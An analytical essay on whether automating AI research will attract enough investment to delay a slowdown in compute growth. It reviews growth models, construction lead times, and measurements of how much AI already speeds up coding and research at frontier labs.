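*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how automation in one area of research affects the others. The model has a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Better chips, for instance, let software researchers run more experiments. It also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

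Growth is "explosive" when the growth rate keeps rising. If output took two years to double, then one year, then six months, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within four years. Economists call that end point a singularity. No real economy could reach it, so a singularity in a model means growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors are automated. The simulation, which is based on recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. This is weak evidence about partial automation, because software research is fully automated in the simulation. A compute slowdown could arrive before AI laboratories automate all of their software research.

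*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, World Commerce Review's summary of the work, reports that explosive growth requires automating 13 per cent of tasks, and that automating 8 per cent is enough to double the economy's balanced growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. If that is roughly right, the loop depends most on whether AI speeds up chip research, and an AI that only writes software faster would contribute less than you would expect from its sales.

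The 13 per cent threshold generously assumes that slow progress on the tasks only people can do never holds back the rest. Under this assumption, if AI takes over 13 per cent of tasks and does a thousand times as much of each, total output rises about 2.5-fold. If output instead requires every task in fixed proportions, it can rise only about 1.15-fold, and only if people move to the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, which is a demanding condition while people still have to direct the AI.

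Both this model and GATE find that the loop is powerful partly because they use semi-endogenous growth theory, in which discoveries become harder to find and steady progress needs ever more research effort. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that in this theory, a shortage of labour and research talent is the main limit on growth. Automation relieves the shortage, so growth accelerates dramatically, and even partial automation can make growth explosive if it is extensive enough.

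Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are qualitative judgements that draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, and they apply after AI has automated AI research. They suggest that expanding chip production could eventually do a lot to accelerate progress, but not that it would do so soon enough to prevent a slowdown around 2030.

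### Adding up the loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in inputs from outside the loops, such as the number of human researchers. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its links.

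The table lists the elasticities in the condition, with simpler symbols than the paper uses. "Pace of discovery" is how much algorithmic efficiency improves in a year. The values are invented for illustration and are not estimates by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Symbol | When this rises by 1 per cent | this changes | by (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | AI capability | pace of discovery | 0.5 |
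| b | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 0.8 |
| f | algorithmic efficiency | pace of discovery | 0.2 |
| y | AI capability | economic output | 0.4 |
| t | training compute | AI capability | 0.8 |
| d | data | AI capability | 0.2 |
| e | experimental compute | pace of discovery | 0.3 |
| k | inference compute for research | pace of discovery | 0.2 |

Three loops enter the condition:

- **Research loop:** a × b ÷ (1 − f). Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
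- **Training and data loop:** y × (t + d). More capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
- **Experiment and inference loop:** b × y × (e + k) ÷ (1 − f). The extra output pays for experiments and for AI researchers' computing time, which lead to better algorithms.

Acceleration sustains itself if the three add up to more than one. Dividing by 1 − f adjusts for how past discoveries affect new ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that f is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A lower f weakens both loops that run through algorithms but leaves the training and data loop unchanged.

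With the invented values, the research loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The training and data loop contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the experiment and inference loop contributes 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2. The sum is 1.1, so progress would keep accelerating, but it would not without the two economic loops.

The paper assumes that a 1 per cent rise in output brings a 1 per cent rise in investment in compute and data. If investment rises only half as much, the two economic loops shrink to 0.2 and 0.1, and the sum falls to 0.8. In this example, self-sustaining acceleration requires investment to rise by more than 0.83 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output. Whether acceleration sustains itself can therefore depend on how investors behave, even when the technical values stay the same.

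One-for-one investment means a constant share of output goes into compute. The recent growth of AI spending doesn't fit this condition well, because the share of world output going to AI has been rising. The condition also leaves out swings in investors' confidence, which can raise or lower investment independently of output.

A sum of 0.8 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but not a later compute slowdown, which requires much less. When the sum is below one, the loops still amplify growth from other sources, such as a larger research staff or cheaper chips. If the elasticities stay constant, the loops multiply the long-run effect of this outside growth by 1 ÷ (1 − sum). The effect doubles with the research loop alone, at 0.5, and is five times as large with a sum of 0.8.

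A one-time increase in investors' spending limit could delay the slowdown in compute growth even without a feedback loop. Suppose early automation gains persuaded investors, just once, to raise their limit on annual spending by a factor of 5.3. Each year that compute triples, spending grows by a factor of about 2.3, so compute could keep tripling for two more years (2.3 × 2.3 ≈ 5.3) before growth slowed, if manufacturers could supply the chips and power.

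A sum above one does not guarantee a delay either. The condition does not specify when the acceleration begins, so it could begin long after chip supply had slowed compute growth. The elasticities can also fall as shortages of compute, data or human labour weaken the links. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that stalls when the other parts fail to keep up.

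The training and data loop has no link to algorithms, so it can work through product sales even if AI contributes nothing to AI research. In the model, automating research adds to investment by making AI more capable, which raises output. Faster research does not directly make investors more optimistic in the model.

The paper's definition of output leaves room for an economic loop, however, because output can mean either world output or one AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is obviously already at work for a single company, which earns more when its AI improves and then buys more chips. But a company can buy more chips by outbidding others, which doesn't increase the world total, and only an increase in total production can delay a worldwide slowdown.

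Output can also mean an AI company's whole budget, including money from investors. The elasticity y then measures how much extra money a given improvement in AI brings in through sales (the revenue channel) or fundraising (the expectations channel). Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations, more than current revenue, finance most of the labs' spending. They ask for credible estimates of how the cost of raising money responds to AI capability. Without such estimates, the investment response in these models is an assumption.

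Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition. In their rough calibration, each step in capability raises research productivity by 9 per cent, but 15 per cent is required. The calibration leaves out the economic loops, partly because they expect these loops to be slower. By that calculation, the research loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, and the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. They plausibly could, but their slowness makes it hard to count on them before 2030.

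### Models that fix compute growth in advance

Many forecasts of AI capability leave out the investment loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, is a clear example because its model has only eight parameters. In the model, research progress depends on human labour, compute, and how hard further improvements have become. As AI automates tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so automating half of the tasks doubles the human effort on each of the rest. Better software and more compute then allow further automation.

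The model has a research loop, but nothing that happens in the model can change the supply of compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, after which growth slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. In the median result, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa points out that the model, unlike GATE, does not track how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress.

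If automation would attract enough investment to raise compute growth, leaving out this effect makes the forecast dates too late. The size of the error depends on how long the model has understated compute growth. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year through 2032, there would be about 2.3 times as much by the end of that year as METR assumes.

In most of METR's simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, which means efficiency grows roughly two- to sixfold a year. Compute also doubles each year, so effective compute grows about four- to twelvefold a year. At that rate, 2.3 times as much compute is equivalent to four to seven months of progress. The added compute would also allow more experiments, which might bring the total gain closer to a year.

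The dates could also be wrong in the other direction. In METR's model, compute still grows by a factor of about 1.95 in 2032, while the forecasts based on chip supply put growth at roughly 1.4 to 1.7 around then. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year from 2030, the world would have less than half of METR's total by the end of 2032. METR's path may therefore already include a strong investment response, even though the model has no mechanism to produce one. Adding an investment loop could then count the same investment twice.

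The investment loop affects the forecast dates more in the model by Whitfill and colleagues than in METR's. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower compute growth would delay one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability by four years. Enough extra investment to prevent the slowdown would remove that delay. The two models differ so much because in METR's, automated research keeps improving software after compute growth slows, while the model by Whitfill and colleagues has no research loop.

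## The case that the gains will be too small or too late

The economic models mostly assume, rather than estimate, how strongly investment responds to better AI, and few of them represent how long construction takes. Sceptics object to both, arguing that extra capital may arrive too late to produce more chips before 2030 and that faster research may give a laboratory nothing more to sell. They also argue that most of AI's value may come from ordinary work, in which case automating research would add little to the total. Forecasts of compute may also already assume that AI will keep getting better at research.

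### Lead times that grow with the investment

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. Nobody knows what a much larger AI model would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for roughly a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. Each increase takes longer to build than the last, so investors must wait longer for the evidence they need for each new decision.

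The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. The dollar figures show how much a laboratory has invested in compute by the time it needs each kind of project, not the price of the project. The last column applies the lead times to a decision made in 2027.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time | Ready if ordered in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | 2027 |
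| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | 2027–2028 |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2028–2029 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 2029–2030 |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years | 2029 |
| A new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 2031–2032 |

Upgrading a chip plant takes two years. Equipment makers, chiefly ASML, need 12 to 18 months to deliver their machines, and the plant then has to install them and learn to produce chips with few defects. Building a new plant takes about three years, and permits and preparation can add several more.

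Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth in spending needed to keep compute tripling. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. But Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, and allowing for longer lead times, it expects the cluster around 2035.

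The rule of thumb doesn't obviously produce a five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would delay the cluster only to about 2032. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate, which makes sense if each round of investment has to wait for the previous one. But it also says that one way it might be wrong is that lead times might grow by four months per step instead of eight, and neither figure matches the one-year rule. There is much better support for some delay than for the 2035 date.

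A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself. If companies kept ordering more each year without waiting for results, a constant four-year lead time would delay every delivery by four years, but deliveries would still grow as fast as orders. Growth slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if investors won't fund the next step until they have seen the last one succeed. In the extreme case, investors wait out the full lead time between tenfold increases in spending. Spending can then grow about 2.2-fold a year with a three-year lead time, but only 1.6-fold with a five-year one. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, the longer lead time would cut growth in compute from about 2.8-fold to 2.1-fold a year.

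Suppose that in 2027 AI's contribution to research persuades investors to spend far more than they had planned. New data centres could be ready by about 2029, but they would need chips. A laboratory that buys more chips from existing plants mostly takes them from other buyers. Upgrading those plants would add some chips from 2029, but would require the ASML machines that forecasters already expect to be scarce by then. New plants would not add any until 2031 or 2032.

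So a change of mind in 2027 could add only a little to the world's compute before 2030, and possibly much more afterwards. That would look more like a slowdown followed by a recovery than a delayed slowdown. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year from 2029 to 2031 instead of threefold, it would end 2031 at an eighth of the level the old trend implied. It would stay at an eighth of the trend even if threefold growth resumed in 2032, and catching up would take years of growth faster than threefold.

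For a new plant to be producing by 2030, someone had to commit to it in 2025 or 2026. Automation gains could have helped fund it only if investors had seen or expected them by then.

Epoch AI acknowledges that companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, compared with a more typical year or two. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Robots, and AI systems that help design projects, might eventually shorten lead times further.

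Colossus shows that a determined company can build a data centre quickly, but data centres were already among the quicker things to build. It is little evidence that chip plants can be built faster, and xAI presumably filled it with chips that other customers would have bought. Epoch AI doesn't expect shorter lead times to prevent a slowdown. World compute still tripled in 2025, but that is too early to be strong evidence against a forecast about projects that take several years.

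A more promising reply is that investors might not have to wait so long for evidence. Epoch AI assumes that they must see a model deployed before they can judge its returns, but accepts that better benchmarks could give them an earlier signal. Visible gains in research speed might also provide one. If investors trusted those gains enough to order the next round of capacity before the last one had paid off, lead times would still delay growth but would slow it less. However, investors would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars on the basis of those gains, years before any sales confirmed their value.

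### Faster research with nothing more to sell

Suppose a model becomes very good at making training code run on fewer chips but no better at handling a customer's accounts. The laboratory's research speeds up, but its product is worth about the same to customers as before. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, but the revenue that pays for compute depends on economic output.

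In their model, even if progress in algorithms accelerates and sustains itself, broad capabilities may not accelerate if better algorithms contribute less and less to them. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 1.1 per cent, but also shrinks the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent. Algorithmic progress accelerates because 1.1 is above one, but the capabilities that customers pay for do not, because 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 is below one.

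Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might surpass people at improving algorithms while a shortage of suitable data holds it back in other practical work. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

The narrow gains might also run out quickly. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. If AI cuts the cost of that process to a tenth, training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process became free, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference more efficient, and less in designing new model architectures. Investors who extrapolated from the first gains could be disappointed.

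AI's performance on messy tasks gives the objection some support. Wiblin reviews several odd experiments that try to measure it. In some, models run simulated vending machines or put on live events, and in another they manage a real cafe and shop, including the employees, deliveries and official forms. Models still struggle with complex real-world tasks like these. Wiblin counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

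The obvious reply is that coding is both narrow and broad, since laboratories use it themselves and also sell it. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They think a "narrow" acceleration might cover coding in general and many parts of mathematics, with real but very uneven effects on the economy. They also think some of the progress could eventually spill over into work that is harder to check.

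Recent progress in software fits this reply fairly well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reports rapid gains on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks, as long as the results are easy and cheap to check and the work doesn't require much originality. He expects AI to complete half of such tasks by the end of 2026, even when they would take a person years or decades. Many customers would pay for this work, and a laboratory could use it too. But research depends heavily on originality and on judgement about results that are hard to check.

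Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, explain why success at coding may not extend to the whole job. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write nearly all machine code, and this has not come close to eliminating software engineers. When AI writes more of the code, engineers spend more time deciding what to build, planning, testing and coordinating with other teams. Developers can easily train a model to pass tests, but it is much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain or meets a customer's vague request. Erdil and colleagues conclude that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it finishes automating.

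If they are right, coding does link research to revenue, but the two could level off together because AI lacks skills that both customers and laboratories need.

Purely narrow progress could still raise profits in another way. Better algorithms make it cheaper to serve customers with a model of a given quality, so a laboratory could earn more from each sale. It would need more chips if lower prices attracted enough new use. Otherwise, it could serve its existing customers with fewer.

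### Most of the value may lie in ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that automating research and development (R&D) would add much less to the economy than automating ordinary jobs. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and about 0.2 to public R&D, together only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more equipment, buildings and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

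Erdil and Barnett also estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in R&D. Total spending on labour is about 20 times spending on R&D labour. A company that does research captures only part of the benefit, because other companies learn from its discoveries. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI laboratories to earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building specialised tools for scientists.

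They doubt that AI could automate research before other work. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Only one of the five most important tasks was among these six. The others required things like preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials safely or directing studies. AI research involves less physical work than medicine, so this example exaggerates the difficulty for AI laboratories. But their broader point is that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could probably do most other jobs too.

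Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize after working at Epoch AI, explained their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, in the episode *AGI is still 30 years away*. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. Besiroglu pointed out that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about a decade, and that a major new capability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, had appeared about once every three orders of magnitude. He thought compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before AI infrastructure took up a sizeable share of world output.

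At the old rate, that would be enough for about one more major capability. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still lack several, including coherence over very long tasks, independent action, and a full understanding of images and sound. On this view, compute growth could slow before AI could do enough ordinary work to fund further growth.

Faster research would not necessarily get around the problem. Erdil and Besiroglu think software progress depends heavily on compute for experiments. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* illustrates this with an estimate from American manufacturing of how easily labour can replace capital. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.7, and a value below one means that a shortage of one input eventually limits what more of the other can achieve. If the same value applied to AI research, and researchers' effort and experiments mattered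 equally to begin with, ten times as much effort with no increase in experiments would raise progress about 2.4-fold, and unlimited effort would raise it only fivefold. But Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of this value for AI research, and the manufacturing figure may be a poor guide.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI could attract enormous investment. They expect broad automation to increase output, which would pay for more chips and more automation, and they think economic growth could eventually become explosive. They disagree with the argument for a later slowdown about what starts this loop and when. If they are right, sales of AI for ordinary work predict future compute better than measurements of research speed do.

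The historical figures also don't show what research is worth to an AI company, because they are averages for the whole economy, while an AI company can put a discovery into every copy of the model it sells. More importantly, if faster research makes broad automation arrive sooner, the two are not competing sources of value, and an investor might value research gains almost entirely for that reason. Erdil and Barnett's best answer is that compute limits how much sooner broad automation could arrive, but that answer depends on their uncertain estimate of substitution.

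Besiroglu told Patel that he would not revise his views much if OpenAI's revenue reached $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40 per cent chance, but that $500 billion would change them a lot. If the frontier companies' combined revenue kept tripling from today's level, it would reach $500 billion in the spring of 2028. A single company would presumably take longer.

Mechanize, which sells simulated work environments for training AI, now concentrates on automating software engineering, and its stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. This focus fits the founders' earlier view as well as it fits a turn towards automating research. Software engineers are well paid and numerous, so their work is a sensible first target for a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

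### Gains that forecasts may already include

A forecast that compute will keep growing quickly until 2028 already assumes that companies will keep paying for it, probably in part because AI will get better at coding and research. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, for instance, relies on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, and OpenAI presumably expected its coding tools to improve when it made that projection. The gains would therefore push spending above plan only if they were larger or came earlier than the planners expected.

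How far continued improvement in partial automation would push AI spending above a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thought that improvement was. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies would spend $4 trillion on AI in 2029 if partial automation kept improving and $1.5 trillion if it stalled. A forecaster who thinks the two outcomes equally likely might predict the average, $2.75 trillion. If improvement continued, spending would be 1.45 times the forecast, a gap equal to about five months of growth at 2.3-fold a year. The gap would be only about one month if the forecaster had been 90 per cent confident of improvement, and about a year if the forecaster had given it a 10 per cent chance.

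This year's progress seems to have been close to what the AI Futures Project expected, but it surprised Greenblatt considerably. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence on coding uplift and revenue to its forecast of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new evidence made the project more confident but shortened its timelines only slightly. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's post that he had almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 per cent to just under 30.

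These are forecasts of capability, and investors may have different expectations. But they show why a visible gain may not change investors' plans. An investor who already shared the AI Futures Project's expectations would have had little reason to spend more, while one who shared Greenblatt's might have had good reason to.

Many forecasts of a slowdown, however, leave open the possibility that investment would respond further. Forecasts based on chip supply start from the number of machines ASML can deliver, and METR's model sets the path of compute in advance. Neither method calculates how much investment an unexpected gain would attract. *Slowdown After 2028* explicitly makes an exception for a transformative commercial success.

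A gain that only keeps compute on trend could also matter. If companies' current plans depend on AI continuing to improve at research, a disappointment could make the slowdown come sooner. Partial automation would then have a large effect on compute by preventing that, even if growth never rose above the forecasts.

To tell whether the loop is extending growth or only keeping it on trend, you would have to compare spending with plans made before the gains became visible. Plans for 2030 and later are the most informative, because companies had already settled much of the construction for 2027 and 2028. If laboratories report faster research and companies then order more lithography machines, chip plants and large turbines than they had planned, that would suggest the loop is extending growth. If companies only carry out their existing plans, the gains are at most keeping growth on trend.

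If automating AI research produced smaller gains than expected, the response of a laboratory's backers would help show whether existing spending plans depend on those gains. If they cancelled orders while product sales stayed strong, expectations about research had probably been supporting the spending. If they kept building, sales or competition were probably the main reason.

Financial markets could provide quicker evidence through the estimates of financing costs that Cunningham and colleagues ask for. A laboratory's share price and borrowing costs should move straight away on news of a gain that investors did not expect, but barely move if they had expected it. Isolating the effect of research would require studying announcements that reveal faster research without also revealing higher sales, and laboratories often report both together.

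Forecasters could make the comparison easier by publishing conditional forecasts, such as how much compute they expect in 2032 if AI doubles research output by 2028, and how much if it raises output by only a tenth. The difference between the two figures would show how strong they think the investment loop is. The gap between each figure and their main forecast would show how much of the gain they have already counted.

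## How much AI already speeds up coding and AI research

By late 2026, AI was helping engineers at the leading labs write several times as much code as before. The labs' models were also improving faster, but by a smaller factor, perhaps two at Anthropic. This gives some support to the first step in the argument for a later slowdown. Investors could still badly misjudge the gain, because it shrinks at each stage between speeding up a single coding task and speeding up how fast a lab's models improve.

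### Coding tasks and code output

The largest gains are on tasks that a computer can score. Whenever Anthropic releases a new version of its model Claude, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

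A laboratory can't expect gains like that across all its work. Its engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains its largest models, and few research problems come with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Results on other tasks are more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but solves few complex debugging problems.

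According to Anthropic's records, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share is a poor measure of productivity, since an engineer might spend as long directing and checking Claude's code as writing it would have taken. Output per engineer is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality.

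Outside the laboratories, AI has increased coding much more than it has increased the number of products released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

### Staff estimates and controlled trials

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, some staff estimated in informal internal Slack polls that the newest model made them up to twelve times as fast.

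METR gives such polls little weight. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like these.

The best-known evidence on how much AI speeds up coding is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their projects, and METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI on. AI made the developers about 20 per cent slower, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

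The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Its developers used models released before Claude 4, and some had little practice with AI tools. METR has since surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. It could not repeat the trial because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools are useful, but it also rules out the most reliable way to measure how useful they are.

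The trial still gives a rough idea of how far off self-reports can be. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same in March, the fourfold gain they reported would be about 2.7-fold. The error need not be the same in a different group with much better tools, but an estimate based on Anthropic's code output gives nearly the same gain.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

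Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four on everything else, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 hours, so the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, output would only double.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this limit because Claude writes code so quickly that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

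The example assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If so, Anthropic's researchers could at most have doubled their code output, because they could at most have doubled their research. But engineers there merge eight times as much code, so either they have found worthwhile uses for a lot more of it or much of the new code is worth very little.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research the eightfold increase implies. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which coding and other work each account for half of a researcher's time:

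research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight). Under this formula, unlike in the fixed-proportions example, researchers can get some value from using more code per project, for instance by running a check they would once have skipped.

Kwa then varies how easily extra code can substitute for other work, and the estimated effect on research stays between about 2.75 and 2.9. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other things, so they must have become at least 23 times faster at coding to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold gain in speed is enough.

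The estimate depends much more on how researchers divided their time before AI. Kwa assumes they spent half of it coding, based on asking people what they find reasonable, but is quite uncertain about this figure. The same formula would give a gain of 1.9 if coding took up only 30 per cent of their time, and 4.3 if it took up 70 per cent.

Some of the extra code is also worth less than the old code, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed issues both with and without access to AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research is close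 to twofold.

People also use AI for work they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such work may be useful in some cases and just fun in others.

Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the increase. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so padding should have inflated all three figures to a similar extent. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, not counting any help with other work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

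### How much research AI does by itself

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. On its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

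The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If supervising Claude on its 26 per cent took no time, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic, which calls the index a prototype, compiled it from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges using its own models to rate them.

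OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio counts the work researchers hand to agents and doesn't mean an agent can replace a researcher.

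The intern still needs a lot of help. In the six months before the announcement, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI reports that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, although it used an AI system to judge success. The writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). Success rates are hard to interpret because researchers decide which tasks to hand over and may get better at picking ones that agents can do.

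At Anthropic, people's attention limits how much AI agents get done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for someone to give instructions, make a decision or approve a step. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Adding thousands more agents would not help much if they all had to wait for the same people.

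That bottleneck would ease if AI had better research judgement, and Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. This suggests that newer models choose more sensibly than older ones. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments at which the researcher had gone wrong.

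In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

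Agents do worse when nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though the outcome fits the laboratories' accounts of the skills their models still lack.

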